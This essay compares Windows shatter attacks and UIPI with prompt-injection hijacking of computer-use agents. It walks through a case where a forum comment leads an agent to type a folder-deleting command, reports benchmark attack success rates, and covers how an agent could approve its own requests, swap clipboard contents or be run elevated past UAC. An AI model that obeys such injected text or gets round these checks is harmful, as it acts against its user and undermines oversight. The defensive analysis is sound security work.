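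Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, brought computer use to its Windows app in early April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code and Cowork now let Anthropic's AI take control* (2026). Anthropic's *Desktop application* describes Claude as working on the user's actual desktop, with other windows hidden by default. Its *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* describes work in background windows only for macOS, so Claude presumably needs the foreground on Windows. Neither page gives the input method or the integrity level.

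According to the set-up instructions, a Mac user must grant the Claude app one system permission to click and type and another to see the screen. On Windows, the user only has to turn on a switch in the app. Windows requires no system permission because it lets any program operate others at the same or a lower integrity level.

Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a product for building agents, also offers computer use. Microsoft describes it as a model that combines vision with reasoning, so it can continue when a button moves or a screen changes. According to Microsoft's *Configure where computer use runs*, it can run either on a pool of Windows machines that Microsoft hosts or on an organisation's own Windows machines registered in Power Automate, Microsoft's tool for automating tasks through scripted steps. An agent on a hosted machine does not have to share a pointer with a person.

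It is unclear how Copilot Studio sends input to other programs and at what integrity level it runs. Power Automate's documentation on UIPI is the best available guide to what might stop it on an organisation's own machine, though the two products may deliver clicks differently.

### What the vendors rule out

OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict which programs their agents may operate. OpenAI's *Computer Use* lists the company's exclusions for the Mac version. *Codex Computer Use on Windows* (Vaughan, 2026), an independent guide, reports the same exclusions for Windows, including UAC prompts.

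| What the agent might operate | Codex | Claude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terminals | no access | may click and scroll but not type |
| Code editors | no exclusion listed | may click and scroll but not type |
| Browsers | allowed with approval | may only look |
| The agent's own app | no access | no exclusion listed |
| Administrator sign-in and security prompts | no access | no exclusion listed |

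OpenAI made the terminal rule because automating a terminal could bypass Codex's security policies. Codex has its own way of running commands, inside a sandbox. According to a second OpenAI page titled *Windows*, the sandbox stops commands from writing outside the working folder or using the network without the user's approval. The stronger of its two modes runs commands under separate accounts with few rights, and the weaker one runs them with a restricted copy of the user's token.

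Both modes also run commands on a private desktop by default, away from the user's windows. Microsoft recommended this for restricted programs before Vista. Close and colleagues showed that a program could open another desktop by name without any privileges, so the private desktop alone may protect less than the separate accounts do.

Computer use works outside the sandbox, on the user's own desktop. If Codex could type into an ordinary terminal window, it could run commands that the sandbox would have blocked, with the user's ordinary rights. Windows would not prevent this, because Codex and the terminal would normally both run at Medium integrity.

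OpenAI gives the same reason for excluding Codex itself. Codex asks for approval in its own window, so an agent that could click there could approve its own requests. Paget's 2003 slides include a similar weakness in Norton AntiVirus 2003, separate from the 2002 attack on VirusScan. Another program could press Norton's "Disable" button.

OpenAI does not explain why Codex can't sign in as an administrator or approve security prompts. On Windows, the operating system already enforces most of this rule.

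Anthropic gives a different reason for its limits, saying they steer Claude towards more precise tools, such as its browser extension for web pages and its command tool for shell commands. Computer use is the slowest method, and Claude is meant to use it only when nothing else can reach the program. The limits also have a security benefit because the command tool can run in a sandbox and computer use can't, though Anthropic does not give this as their purpose. Claude's requests to use terminals, File Explorer or Windows Settings trigger an extra warning.

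According to one of Anthropic's two pages, Claude is allowed to view investment and trading platforms, but according to the other, the app blocks them by default.

Each vendor enforces these rules in its own software. Windows has no list of programs that an AI agent may not use. The rules presumably do not apply when a user connects Codex or Claude Code to Cua Driver. Bonacci describes no excluded programs, although Cua's documentation mentions an optional "bounded" mode for real work.

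### Changing one setting in an elevated program

Suppose Alice, an administrator, has opened a backup program and approved its request for administrator rights. Its window shows that the nightly backup starts at 02:00. She asks an agent running at Medium integrity to change the time to 04:00.

The agent starts with a screenshot, which will probably show the backup program's window as usual because programs of all integrity levels share the screen. The model can read "02:00" and find the Save button, but the picture may not show that the program is elevated. The UI Automation tree is probably missing or nearly empty, since Google Project Zero found that an ordinary screen reader can't read an administrator program's windows. An agent that uses only screenshots may therefore not notice a problem until it tries to act.

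If the agent uses Cua Driver, each method then fails:

- **UI Automation.** Microsoft states, in its instructions for Power Automate, that Windows prevents UI Automation from interacting with an application that has higher privileges than the user's automation tool.
- **PostMessage.** UIPI blocks the message, and the call fails with error code 5, "access denied".
- **SendInput.** The driver can bring the window to the front, but the clicks and keystrokes do not arrive.

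Bonacci suggests SendInput for programs that ignore posted messages. If an agent treats the backup program as one of these and switches to SendInput, it will interrupt Alice and still fail.

Microsoft's *UIPI issues with UI and browser automation actions* documents the error that Power Automate produces in this situation. The message begins, "Some simulated input commands were not sent successfully." It then gives a Windows security feature such as UIPI as the most common reason, and adds that a program can send commands only to applications of the same or lower elevation.

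The message gives only a likely reason because SendInput does not report when UIPI is responsible. Microsoft's article lists several other possible causes, including a locked desktop, a screen saver, an open UAC dialog and a minimised Remote Desktop window. In the first three cases, SendInput probably fails because Windows has switched to a different desktop while the automation tool is still running on the Default desktop.

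An agent can't tell from this error whether the backup program is elevated or the screen is locked. It has to take another screenshot to check. If the screenshot shows the program's window with 02:00 still in the box, elevation is the more likely cause. OpenAI and Anthropic do not document what information their models receive when Windows blocks a click.

The agent might instead close the backup program's window, if Alice had started it normally, and open it again as administrator. Windows then asks for consent, but the agent can't answer because the prompt appears on the Winlogon desktop, which ordinary programs can't open. Bonacci notes that the functions for listing windows, capturing the screen and reading the UI Automation tree all work on the caller's own desktop. The agent therefore can't use them to see the prompt or find its Yes button.

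Users can configure Windows to show the prompt on their own desktop. A screenshot might then include it, but the agent still couldn't press Yes, because UIPI blocks a Medium-integrity program from sending input to consent.exe, the program that displays the prompt. Under Administrator Protection, the user also has to verify their identity with a method such as a PIN or fingerprint.

Alice can approve the prompt herself, but the backup program then starts at High integrity while the agent stays at Medium, so she has to change the time too.

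The agent may still be able to change the setting without using the window. If the backup program keeps its schedule in a file in Alice's own folder, against Microsoft's advice, an agent that can run commands could edit the file. UIPI wouldn't prevent this because it protects the program's window, not the files the program reads.

### Ways to remove the obstacle

The simplest solution is to run the target program without administrator rights. Microsoft suggests clearing the "Run this program as an administrator" option in the program's properties. This works for software that somebody elevated out of habit, but it would not suit a backup program that has to read every user's files.

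Microsoft also suggests lowering the UAC setting during automation and restoring it afterwards, so that prompts don't interrupt the work. Windows can't limit this change to the automation tool, so it reduces protection for the whole machine. A malicious program that asks for administrator rights during that time may trigger a weaker prompt or none. On servers, a frequent source of interruptions is Server Manager, an administration tool that can trigger a UAC prompt when it opens at logon. Microsoft's article explains how to stop it from opening automatically, which is safer than lowering the UAC setting.

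Power Automate can also press a button through the program's own interface instead of imitating a physical click. Microsoft recommends this method for web pages and for controls that support it. It may help when the screen is locked or a Remote Desktop window is minimised, but an elevated program blocks it too.

#### Running the agent as administrator

OpenAI recommends starting the Codex app with "Run as administrator" for a different reason, when Codex needs to run commands with elevated permissions. The agent then inherits that level. An agent that clicks and types from a High process could also operate Alice's backup program, since UIPI does not separate programs at the same level.

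Alice would be granting the agent far more access than she needs to. Programs the agent starts would normally be elevated too, without a UAC prompt for each one. The agent could change machine-wide settings and operate every other elevated program in her session. It would also still read web pages and email from strangers, any of which might contain a prompt injection (text that an AI system follows as an instruction).

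#### Giving the automation tool UI Access

Power Automate offers a narrower option. It normally runs with the rights of the user who starts it, so it can't operate elevated programs. From version 2.68, an administrator can add a registry entry to enable UI Access mode, which is off by default. The component that operates other programs then starts with UI Access, while the rest of Power Automate keeps its ordinary rights. The mode works whether or not a user is present.

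A person building an automation usually records a control by holding Ctrl and clicking it. This does not work properly on elevated programs, so Microsoft tells users to select the control with a separate inspection tool.

Microsoft warns that UI Access mode may create security risks because it lets a less privileged application automate more privileged ones. Power Automate, which presumably gives the component its instructions, still runs at Medium integrity. A malicious program that could change an automation might then use the component to reach elevated windows that it could not reach directly. This is an inference from the design, and Microsoft describes the risk only in general terms.

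Microsoft says that the component runs at "medium+" integrity but does not define the term. The term fits Google Project Zero's account of UI Access programs, which start at Medium plus 16 (0x2010) for a standard user and at High for an administrator.

Microsoft makes no such distinction for Power Automate. It may have had only standard users in mind, or Power Automate may not start the component through the UAC service, which applies these rules. Project Zero's account is more reliable on the UAC service, because its researcher studied that service in detail, while Microsoft's statement is one sentence in a set-up guide. So if the UAC service starts the component for an administrator, the component should run at High integrity, however Microsoft describes it. Reading the integrity level from the component's token on an administrator's machine would settle the question.

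The answer matters because only a High component could load code into elevated programs as well as operate their windows.

Microsoft has said that a UI Access program running slightly above Medium integrity can't access elevated windows, which Project Zero disputed. The Power Automate page also weakens Microsoft's statement, because it describes a medium+ component that operates elevated windows through UI Automation.

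### What a Medium agent can still reach

An agent doesn't need these workarounds for most of what people do on a computer. Browsers, email programs, word processors and ordinary terminals normally run at Medium or below, so UIPI lets an agent running at Medium operate them.

In the browser, the agent can use any website where the user is signed in. OpenAI warns that a website may treat the agent's clicks and submitted forms as the user's own. Bank transfers and online purchases don't involve Windows or require administrator rights. In an email program, the agent can write to anyone in the user's name. It can also change or delete the user's documents, because these normally have Medium integrity too.

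An ordinary terminal gives an agent more freedom than any of these. An agent that could type there could run any command that Alice could run without administrator rights, including commands that delete her files or change which programs start when she signs in. The only barrier is the vendors' own rules, and each vendor's rules cover only its own agents. For example, Codex cannot press the approval button in its own window, but UIPI would let another agent running at Medium integrity press it.

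The agent can also influence elevated programs indirectly, through the clipboard they share with other programs. OpenAI states that Codex can interact with the clipboard while it uses a program. If Alice copies a folder path for her elevated backup program and the agent then replaces the path on the clipboard, she may paste the wrong path into the backup program herself.

Both vendors ask the user to approve each program before the agent uses it. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes a list of always-allowed programs that users can review and shorten. Claude's approvals last for the session, or for 30 minutes in coding sessions that start from its phone-based Dispatch feature. Both agents may also ask before certain sensitive actions. But approving an email program gives the agent access to every message in it, not only the one the user had in mind.

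The approvals do not fully contain an agent either. In Anthropic's example, Claude clicks a link in an approved email program, and the link may open Chrome even if the user has never approved Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window, but it can't stop the link from opening.

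## Does a hijacked agent repeat the shatter attack?

An agent running at Medium integrity can do a great deal in its user's name. An attacker may be able to choose what it does by putting a prompt injection in something the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. The attacker doesn't have to log on to the user's computer or run a program there.

A hijacked agent resembles a shatter attack in that a program uses its rights for somebody who lacks them. Following one attack through Windows and checking the integrity level at each step can show how far the resemblance goes.

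### From a web page to a terminal

Suppose Alice asks an agent to install a program by following the advice in a forum thread. Her agent is allowed to type in terminals, unlike Codex, which does not operate them, and Claude, which does not type in them. A stranger has added a comment to the thread claiming that the installation works only after running a certain command, which actually deletes one of Alice's folders. The agent reads the thread, opens an ordinary terminal and types the command.

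If Alice's browser displays web pages in a Low process, as Internet Explorer did in Protected Mode, Windows permits every step:

| Step | Integrity levels | Why Windows permits it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The browser displays the comment | Low | Displaying text needs no special rights |
| The agent's program reads the page from the screen or the UI Automation tree | Medium reads from Low | No rule stops a program from reading less trusted data |
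| The program passes the page to the AI model, which returns a command to type | Medium throughout | The model usually runs on a server that Windows knows nothing about, and the program keeps its level |
| The program types the command into the terminal | Medium to Medium | UIPI allows input to a program of equal level |
| The terminal runs the command | Medium | A new process normally gets its parent's level |
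| The command deletes the folder | Medium acts on Medium | The no-write-up rule protects only higher objects, and Alice has full control of her own files |

If the stranger had instead put code on the page and the code had taken control of the browser, it would have run at Low integrity. The no-write-up rule would have stopped it from deleting the folder, and UIPI would have stopped it from typing into the terminal. The text succeeds because the agent acts on it at Medium integrity.

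Microsoft built integrity levels to keep potentially malicious code from the internet from changing a user's files or manipulating other programs. In Alice's case, the stranger does both without running any code from the internet, because the command that deletes the folder is part of Windows.

### The agent as a carrier

Biba's strict model would have stopped this chain at the second step, because a Medium program could not have read a Low page. Windows has no such rule, and it does not lower a program's level when the program reads less trusted data. Microsoft designed its integrity policies to control access to objects, not primarily to limit the flow of information between them.

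For most programs, this does little harm. A word processor that opens a stranger's letter displays the words without acting on them. Its behaviour changes only if the file is malformed in a way that exploits a programming error. In a computer-use agent, the words can determine the next action even if the code that reads them has no error. An agent's normal work always involves doing what the missing rule would forbid.

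Microsoft left developers two precautions, running at Low integrity or verifying the data first. An agent at Low integrity could read the forum but not type into Alice's terminal, so it could not do the job she gave it.

Verification is also difficult because the stranger's comment is ordinary text, and a thread about installing software normally contains commands to run. Alice told the agent to follow the thread's advice. No check on the form of the text can separate the harmful command from the useful ones around it, so the agent has to work out what a command does and whether Alice would want that.

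Microsoft suggested that developers think about how untrusted data flows into more trusted programs, and referred them to the Clark-Wilson model. In that model, outside data becomes trusted only after a certified procedure has processed it. An agent has no such procedure between reading and typing, so text from a Low-integrity page leaves the agent as Medium-integrity input.

### Hardy's compiler

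*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) named this kind of failure. It tells what Hardy calls a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into a form the machine can execute. A customer could name a file where the compiler should write debugging information. Tymshare also wanted the compiler to record statistics on how people used the programming language in a file in a system folder called SYSX, so it gave the compiler permission to write to files in that folder.

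The company's billing records were in the same folder. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging information. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had a licence for the folder, and the debugging information overwrote the billing records.

Hardy looks for somebody to blame and for a check that would have helped, and finds neither:

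- The compiler could not reject every file outside the customer's own folder, because customers had good reasons to write elsewhere.
- It could not reject the folder SYSX, since the folder's name did not exist when the programmers wrote this code, and some customers might have a right to write there.
- A special rule for the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed.

The code had been correct when the programmers wrote it. It became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler the licence.

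Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and its own licence. The compiler was meant to use its licence to write the statistics and the customer's rights to write the debugging information, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which authority to use for each. Tymshare added a way for a program to switch between its two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two.

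Hardy concluded that operating systems should use capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and permit the holder to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

### Who is the deputy?

In the attack that switched off Norton AntiVirus 2003, the antivirus program was the confused deputy. It had the right to turn off the machine's protection, and it used that right on behalf of another program that sent it a click message.

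In the 2002 attack, VirusScan used its rights for a party that lacked them, as Hardy's compiler did, but it ran code the attacker had supplied, while the compiler ran only what its programmers had written. Once an attacker's code runs inside a program, capabilities would limit the damage only to whatever that program can access, which for a LocalSystem program is almost everything.

When Alice loses her folder, the confused deputy is the agent, not the terminal, because the terminal's job is to run commands for Alice and the programs she starts, including the agent.

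In a shatter attack, the deputy is the program that receives the forged input, but a hijacked agent is a deputy that sends the input. UIPI checks whether the sender may operate the receiver, and Alice's agent has that permission. The mistake happened earlier, when the model treated a stranger's sentence as part of Alice's request, and Windows does not check that step.

The agent also has a problem that the compiler did not have. A programmer could tell the compiler's two files apart, because the name of the statistics file was built into the compiler and the name of the debugging file came from the customer. The programmer lacked only a way to pass that distinction on to the operating system. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) traces prompt injection to language models' inability to distinguish reliably between a user's instructions and untrusted data. Even if an operating system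 let an agent declare whose authority it was using, the protection would still depend on the agent identifying that authority correctly.

### What carries over

Window messages do not identify their sender, though Paget proposed in 2003 that they should. An agent's software can already record that a piece of text came from a web page, but the model may follow instructions in that text anyway. Anthropic describes a prompt injection as an instruction hidden in a tool result, the content an agent gets back when it uses a tool, that the model follows as if it had come from the user.

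Meta has trained a model, SecAlign, to put trusted instructions ahead of untrusted data, but Liao and colleagues found that it still followed malicious instructions in about half of 50 high-risk tasks. Paget's proposal would have suited ordinary programs, which apply a rule the same way every time, but it offers less protection when the receiver is a language model.

The terminal is in the position that VirusScan was in. It receives keystrokes and can't distinguish Alice's from a program's. Checking their content wouldn't help either, because Alice might well type the same command herself.

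As in the shatter attack, the attacker borrows someone else's authority. The stranger has no account on Alice's computer but can use hers, including any website where she is signed in. In 2002 the attacker gained LocalSystem's rights, but an ordinary user's rights are often enough. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) includes tests of agents on legal work, in which injected text could make an agent send confidential messages to the wrong person. This attack succeeded in up to 88.2% of cases against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in the agent framework OpenClaw. Sending an email does not require administrator rights, so integrity levels do not prevent it.

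### What differs

| | Shatter attack in 2002 | Hijacked agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the attacker supplies | a program running on the victim's desktop | text that the agent will read |
| Access the attacker needs | a logon to that machine | a place to publish or send text |
| Rights of the two programs | very unequal | usually equal |
| What the user agreed to | nothing | an agent that operates other programs |
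| Fault in the receiving program | usually an unsafe message or a programming error | none |
| Whether it works | predictable once the attacker knows the address | varies from one attempt to the next |

Who is at risk depends on the access an attacker needs. Microsoft rated the WM_TIMER flaw as no danger over the internet and little danger to servers that only trusted administrators could log on to. An agent that reads public web pages, however, can take in text written by anyone. One page can also reach many victims because, as Anthropic points out, the same hidden instruction can compromise any agent that processes it.

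The user's consent makes the attack harder to block. Nobody wanted a guest's program to change a text box in VirusScan, so Microsoft could forbid it and break only a few unusual programs. But Alice installed the agent to type into other programs. The stranger's attack uses the same permission as her own request, so Windows could not block the attack without also blocking her request.

The attack also needs no memory fault. Microsoft could fix WM_TIMER, but the terminal in Alice's case has no comparable defect, because it is designed to run the text it receives.

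### How often do the attacks succeed?

Liao and colleagues built a test for attacks that cross from web content to the local system. They connected an Ubuntu Linux virtual machine to private copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing service. The attacker could write only where an ordinary user could, such as in a forum comment or chat message, and could not see or change the user's instructions.

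The test combined 9 everyday tasks, such as installing software, with 24 harmful goals, including deleting files, stopping a system service and sending private files to the attacker. Each combination had four versions, for a total of 864 cases. After each run, a script checked whether the harm had occurred on the machine.

In the main experiment, the researchers placed each agent directly on the page with the injected text. They tried each case three times and counted an attack as successful if any try worked. The attacks succeeded in 66.2% of cases against OpenAI's GPT-4o and 42.9% against the computer-use version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4o attempted the harmful goal in 92.5% of cases, so when an attack on it failed, the reason was often that it lacked the skill to finish the task.

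Operator, OpenAI's early computer-use agent, had the lowest rate, 7.6%. It asks the user to confirm critical actions and pauses when it detects a possible injection. The researchers assumed that an attentive person would stop the attack at either point. When they simulated a person who approved everything, the rate rose to 30.9%.

Most of the agents were more vulnerable to chat messages than to forum comments or shared files, though Operator with its checks was not. Liao and colleagues suggest that agents may trust a direct message more than a public comment, and that sending files looks more natural in a chat program. A sender may therefore gain some influence merely by appearing trustworthy, although the attacker wrote the text in every case.

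The researchers then took 50 of the most successful cases and had newer agents do the whole task from the user's request onward. *SIR* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) tested more recent models on 50 randomly chosen forum cases from the same benchmark. Its attack program revised its text after each failure and had up to 10 attempts per case. An attack counted only if the agent also finished the user's task in the same run.

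| Test | Agent | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liao and colleagues, whole task | Operator, with an attentive user | 10% |
| | Operator, with every check approved | 42% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 83% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% |
| Xiong and colleagues, up to 10 attempts | Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 24% |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% |

Opus 4.5 was more vulnerable than older agents partly because it was more capable. Older agents often failed to find the page with the injected text or to carry out the harmful task. Opus 4.6 recognised the injection in half of the cases, while Opus 4.5 recognised it in only three cases.

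Xiong and colleagues also tried the benchmark's original injections, which do not change in response to failure. These succeeded in 16% of cases against Opus 4.6, 4% against Opus 4.8 and none against Gemini 3.5 Flash, so a test with fixed attacks alone would have made Gemini look immune. Some of the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks may come from the extra attempts, since a model does not respond identically each time. The 16% is much lower than the 50% that Liao and colleagues measured for Opus 4.6. Liao and colleagues selected the most dangerous cases, whereas Xiong and colleagues drew theirs at random and defined success more strictly.

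The cases in both studies come from a benchmark that runs on Ubuntu, so the results do not show how an agent would fare under UIPI. Some of the harmful goals, such as deleting a system folder, require administrator rights. On Windows, an agent running at Medium integrity could not achieve these goals without the user's approval. It could achieve others, such as deleting or uploading the user's own files, because Windows treats those files as Medium objects.

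#### Attacks by human competitors

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British government's AI Security Institute were among the organisations that took part in the research. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer to the user.

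In the competition, attacks on computer-use agents succeeded in 3.13% of attempts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable model, at 16.2%, while Claude Opus 4.5 was at 1.1%. Liao and colleagues found a rate of 83% for Opus 4.5, which shows how much the rate depends on the method. The competition counted every failed attempt by every participant, including beginners, whereas Liao and colleagues selected cases that had already worked. The competition's computer-use scenarios also used web interfaces such as booking systems, so they did not test whether an attack could reach local files.

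Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less. But the researchers add that even a low rate matters if an agent processes thousands of outside items every day.

An attack on an agent that must stay hidden resembles the 2002 attack, in which VirusScan kept working normally after an attacker had put instructions into its text box. Users may notice an agent typing a strange command if they watch the screen, but they may not learn of the attack if they read only the final answer.

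#### The newest models

Anthropic reports much lower attack success rates for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. Anthropic used an attack tool from the security company Gray Swan that had adapted to the test scenarios, and allowed 200 attempts in each of 14 computer-use scenarios. Without extra safeguards, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. For Opus 4.8, 7.14% succeeded, across 7 scenarios.

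The improvement since early 2026 is even larger. VentureBeat reports, from Anthropic's February figures, that a single attempt against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards on.

Some other companies' models remain more vulnerable. Anthropic ran 1,130 attacks from a later Gray Swan competition against several models and estimated an attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts at 2.0% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has an interest in the result, but the comparison may have favoured its competitors, because Anthropic tested Claude without added safeguards, while the other companies' public services may have had some.

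Xiong and colleagues did not test Opus 5, so the evidence for its resistance on the desktop comes mainly from a 14-scenario test that its own developer ran.

### Does the precedent mislead?

A critic could cite Microsoft's 2002 statement that the WM_TIMER flaw gave an attacker nothing if both programs had the same privileges. Alice's agent and her terminal have the same privileges, so by this standard nothing went wrong between them. The shatter attack exploited a fault in how Windows connected two programs, which Microsoft could repair by checking a list of callbacks and later by comparing the programs' integrity levels. In Alice's case, the connection worked properly and the error happened inside the agent.

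On this view, phishing is the better precedent. When a clerk follows instructions in a forged letter and pays a fraudster, the bank's payment system has not failed. The clerk needed better judgement, and so does the agent. An analyst who begins with shatter attacks will look for another barrier between windows, but such a barrier would not have protected Alice's folder.

The critic can add that agents' judgement is improving quickly. The success rate of a single attack on Anthropic's models fell from 17.8% to 0.54% in about five months, without any change to Windows. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Ordinary programs never became good enough at recognising forged messages to make UIPI unnecessary, but a sufficiently careful agent might remove the need for a new barrier.

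The critic is right about the barrier between windows. UIPI compares the agent's privileges with the terminal's and doesn't check who wrote the command. A stricter version would stop Alice's own requests too.

But Microsoft's 2002 standard compares two programs, and the stranger in Alice's case has no program on her machine. The stranger started with no rights there and ended up able to use Alice's. Windows can't detect this gain because an access token records whose rights a process has, not who wrote the text the process is following.

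In Vista, Microsoft introduced integrity levels to restrict less trustworthy programs that run under the same user's account as more trusted ones. A web page's code gets less trust than Alice's other programs even though it runs as Alice. The page's text loses that lower status when it passes through an agent. Paget had made a similar point in 2002 with the example of a malicious program that uses Internet Explorer to get past a firewall.

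The phishing comparison describes the agent's mistake well, but it leaves out how the agent's authority is arranged. Hardy's compiler made no error of judgement, yet Tymshare lost its billing records because the compiler had its own authority and let someone else choose the target. An agent is in the same position whenever it reads the open web and can type into a terminal. Better judgement makes the failure rarer but doesn't change that arrangement.

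It is less certain how rare hijacking has become than the critic's figures suggest. Without extra safeguards, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 11 of the 129 browser scenarios when the model used extended thinking. The figure of zero applies when Anthropic's software, separate from the model, also inspects incoming text and blocks dangerous actions. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

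## What would an equivalent barrier for agents have to check?

When a stranger's forum comment makes Alice's agent delete one of her folders, UIPI does not block the deletion, because the agent and the terminal both run at Medium integrity. A barrier that stopped this attack would have to check something about where the command came from. Windows has some measures that record or limit where commands come from, and Microsoft considered and rejected others. Each can be adapted to agents and tested on Alice's case.

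### Marking keystrokes that software generates

Paget wanted Windows to tell programs when a message came from other software. Windows provides this information for keystrokes through low-level keyboard hooks, which are functions that a program installs and Windows calls for each key event before the event reaches its target. Microsoft's *KBDLLHOOKSTRUCT structure (winuser.h)* describes the record that the function receives, in which Windows sets one flag if any process injected the event and a second if that process ran at a lower integrity level. According to Microsoft's *LowLevelKeyboardProc callback function*, the hook can also block the event. A terminal's developer could therefore use a hook to discard all typing that software generates.

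The flags would look like this if the agent and the terminal both ran at Medium:

| What happens in the terminal | Injected | From a lower level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice types a command on her keyboard | no | no |
| The agent types a command that Alice asked for | yes | no |
| The agent types the stranger's command | yes | no |
| A dictation program types what Alice says | yes | no |

A terminal that rejected injected keystrokes would protect the folder, but it would also block Alice's dictation and the commands the agent types at her request. If it accepted injected keystrokes, the stranger's command would get through. The flags describe only the program that delivered the keystroke, so the terminal can't use them to tell whether a stranger influenced the agent earlier.

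An agent can also avoid the hook. Cua Driver, which Bonacci describes, tries UI Automation and posted messages before SendInput, and the first two don't go through the keyboard input stream that the hook monitors.

The terminal could instead ask Alice to confirm each injected command, but this would work only if she read and understood each one. When Liao and colleagues simulated a user who approved everything, Operator became much easier to attack.

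Microsoft wants Windows to identify agents more precisely. Its *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) includes the principle that people should be able to distinguish an agent's actions from a user's. Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) reports that the identity controls for this will come later. If Windows recorded whether an agent or a user took each action, an investigator could establish that the agent, rather than Alice, deleted her folder. To find out why, the investigator would also need a log of what the agent had read.

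### Lowering the agent's trust after it reads

The low-water-mark rule, which Microsoft rejected for Vista, lowers a program to the level of any less trusted data it reads. In Alice's case it would work as follows:

1. The agent starts at Medium.
2. It reads the forum thread in a browser that runs at Low, and Windows lowers the agent to Low.
3. It tries to type the stranger's command into the terminal, which runs at Medium, and UIPI blocks the keystrokes.

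The folder survives, but the agent can't type the useful commands from the thread either. It also can't finish an email or spreadsheet it was working on before opening the browser.

The restriction would have to last for the rest of the conversation, because anything a language model has read stays in its context, the text it works from, and can influence any later step. Alice would have to start a new conversation to get a Medium agent back, and she couldn't give it the old agent's notes without bringing the stranger's text along.

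The rule would also miss many attacks, because Windows assigns integrity levels to programs and files regardless of who wrote the text in them. If the stranger sent the same instructions by email, Alice's email program would display them at Medium integrity and the agent would keep its level. Windows would need a separate label for text from outside, and only the email program or the agent's own software could supply it.

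UIPI would also need to change, because it keeps using the integrity level it first read for a process and might not detect a later drop.

### Separating the model that plans from the model that reads

In 2023 the software developer Simon Willison proposed dividing an agent between two language models, so that reading untrusted text would not taint everything the agent did. One model makes the decisions and never sees untrusted content, while the other reads that content but can't choose actions. Two systems from 2025 build on this design: CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, and FIDES, whose code Microsoft publishes.

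CaMeL handles a request in four steps:

1. The planning model receives the user's request and writes a complete plan as a short computer program, including what to do in different circumstances.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, carries out the plan.
3. When a step needs information from outside, the interpreter has the reading model extract it and stores the answer as a value. The planning model never sees this value.
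4. Before the interpreter uses a tool, it checks a policy that specifies which information may go where.

The interpreter can make this check because it keeps a graph of how each value was derived. CaMeL thus applies the idea behind the low-water-mark rule to individual pieces of data, and the rest of the agent stays trusted. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes an extension to CaMeL, notes that CaMeL's policies have no explicit way to state requirements about a whole run. For example, a policy can forbid a particular tool call, but it can't easily require an agent that switches off a backup to eventually switch it back on.

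FIDES asks its planning model for one action at a time and hides the results of earlier tool calls from it.

If Alice asked a CaMeL agent to summarise the forum thread, the plan would be to open the thread, read it and show her the summary. The stranger could distort the summary, but no step types into a terminal, so the folder would be safe.

Alice's actual request is harder, because she wants the agent to follow the thread's advice and the planning model can't see that advice. The planning model could write a step that types whatever command the reading model finds. The stranger's command would then reach the terminal as data, and Alice would lose the folder even though the agent had followed its plan exactly. A policy could stop text from a web page from reaching a terminal, but this would also block useful commands. The most workable policy is probably to show Alice the command and ask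 for her approval, which again depends on her judgement. She would be asked only when outside text was about to reach a terminal, so she would see fewer requests than if she had to approve every injected command at the terminal.

#### Plans for a screen the planner cannot see

CaMeL's policies suit agents that use named tools. For example, a policy for a tool that sends email can restrict the recipients. But a click at a given position might log in, delete data or open a malicious website, depending on what is on the screen. A computer-use agent also normally looks at the screen before every action, which CaMeL's planning model must not do.

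*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted both systems to computer-use agents. It kept the separation between the two models but left out the policies because they did not transfer to clicks. The planner has to foresee what might appear on the screen. In a typical part of a plan, the reading model describes the screen, followed by a yes-or-no question written in advance, such as whether a cookie banner is visible. The interpreter uses the answer to choose between branches the planner has already written.

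These plans average 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo, an earlier benchmark for agents with named tools. About half of the steps are fallbacks that do not run.

The researchers tested the CaMeL version on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 everyday tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. They gave each agent the tasks that, to judge by the numbers, it had solved without the defence:

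| Agent that reads the screen | Tasks | Solved in one attempt | Solved within five attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UI-TARS-1.5, a small open model | 60 | 41.7% | 65.0% |
| OpenCUA, a larger open model | 76 | 28.9% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 28.4% | 56.9% |

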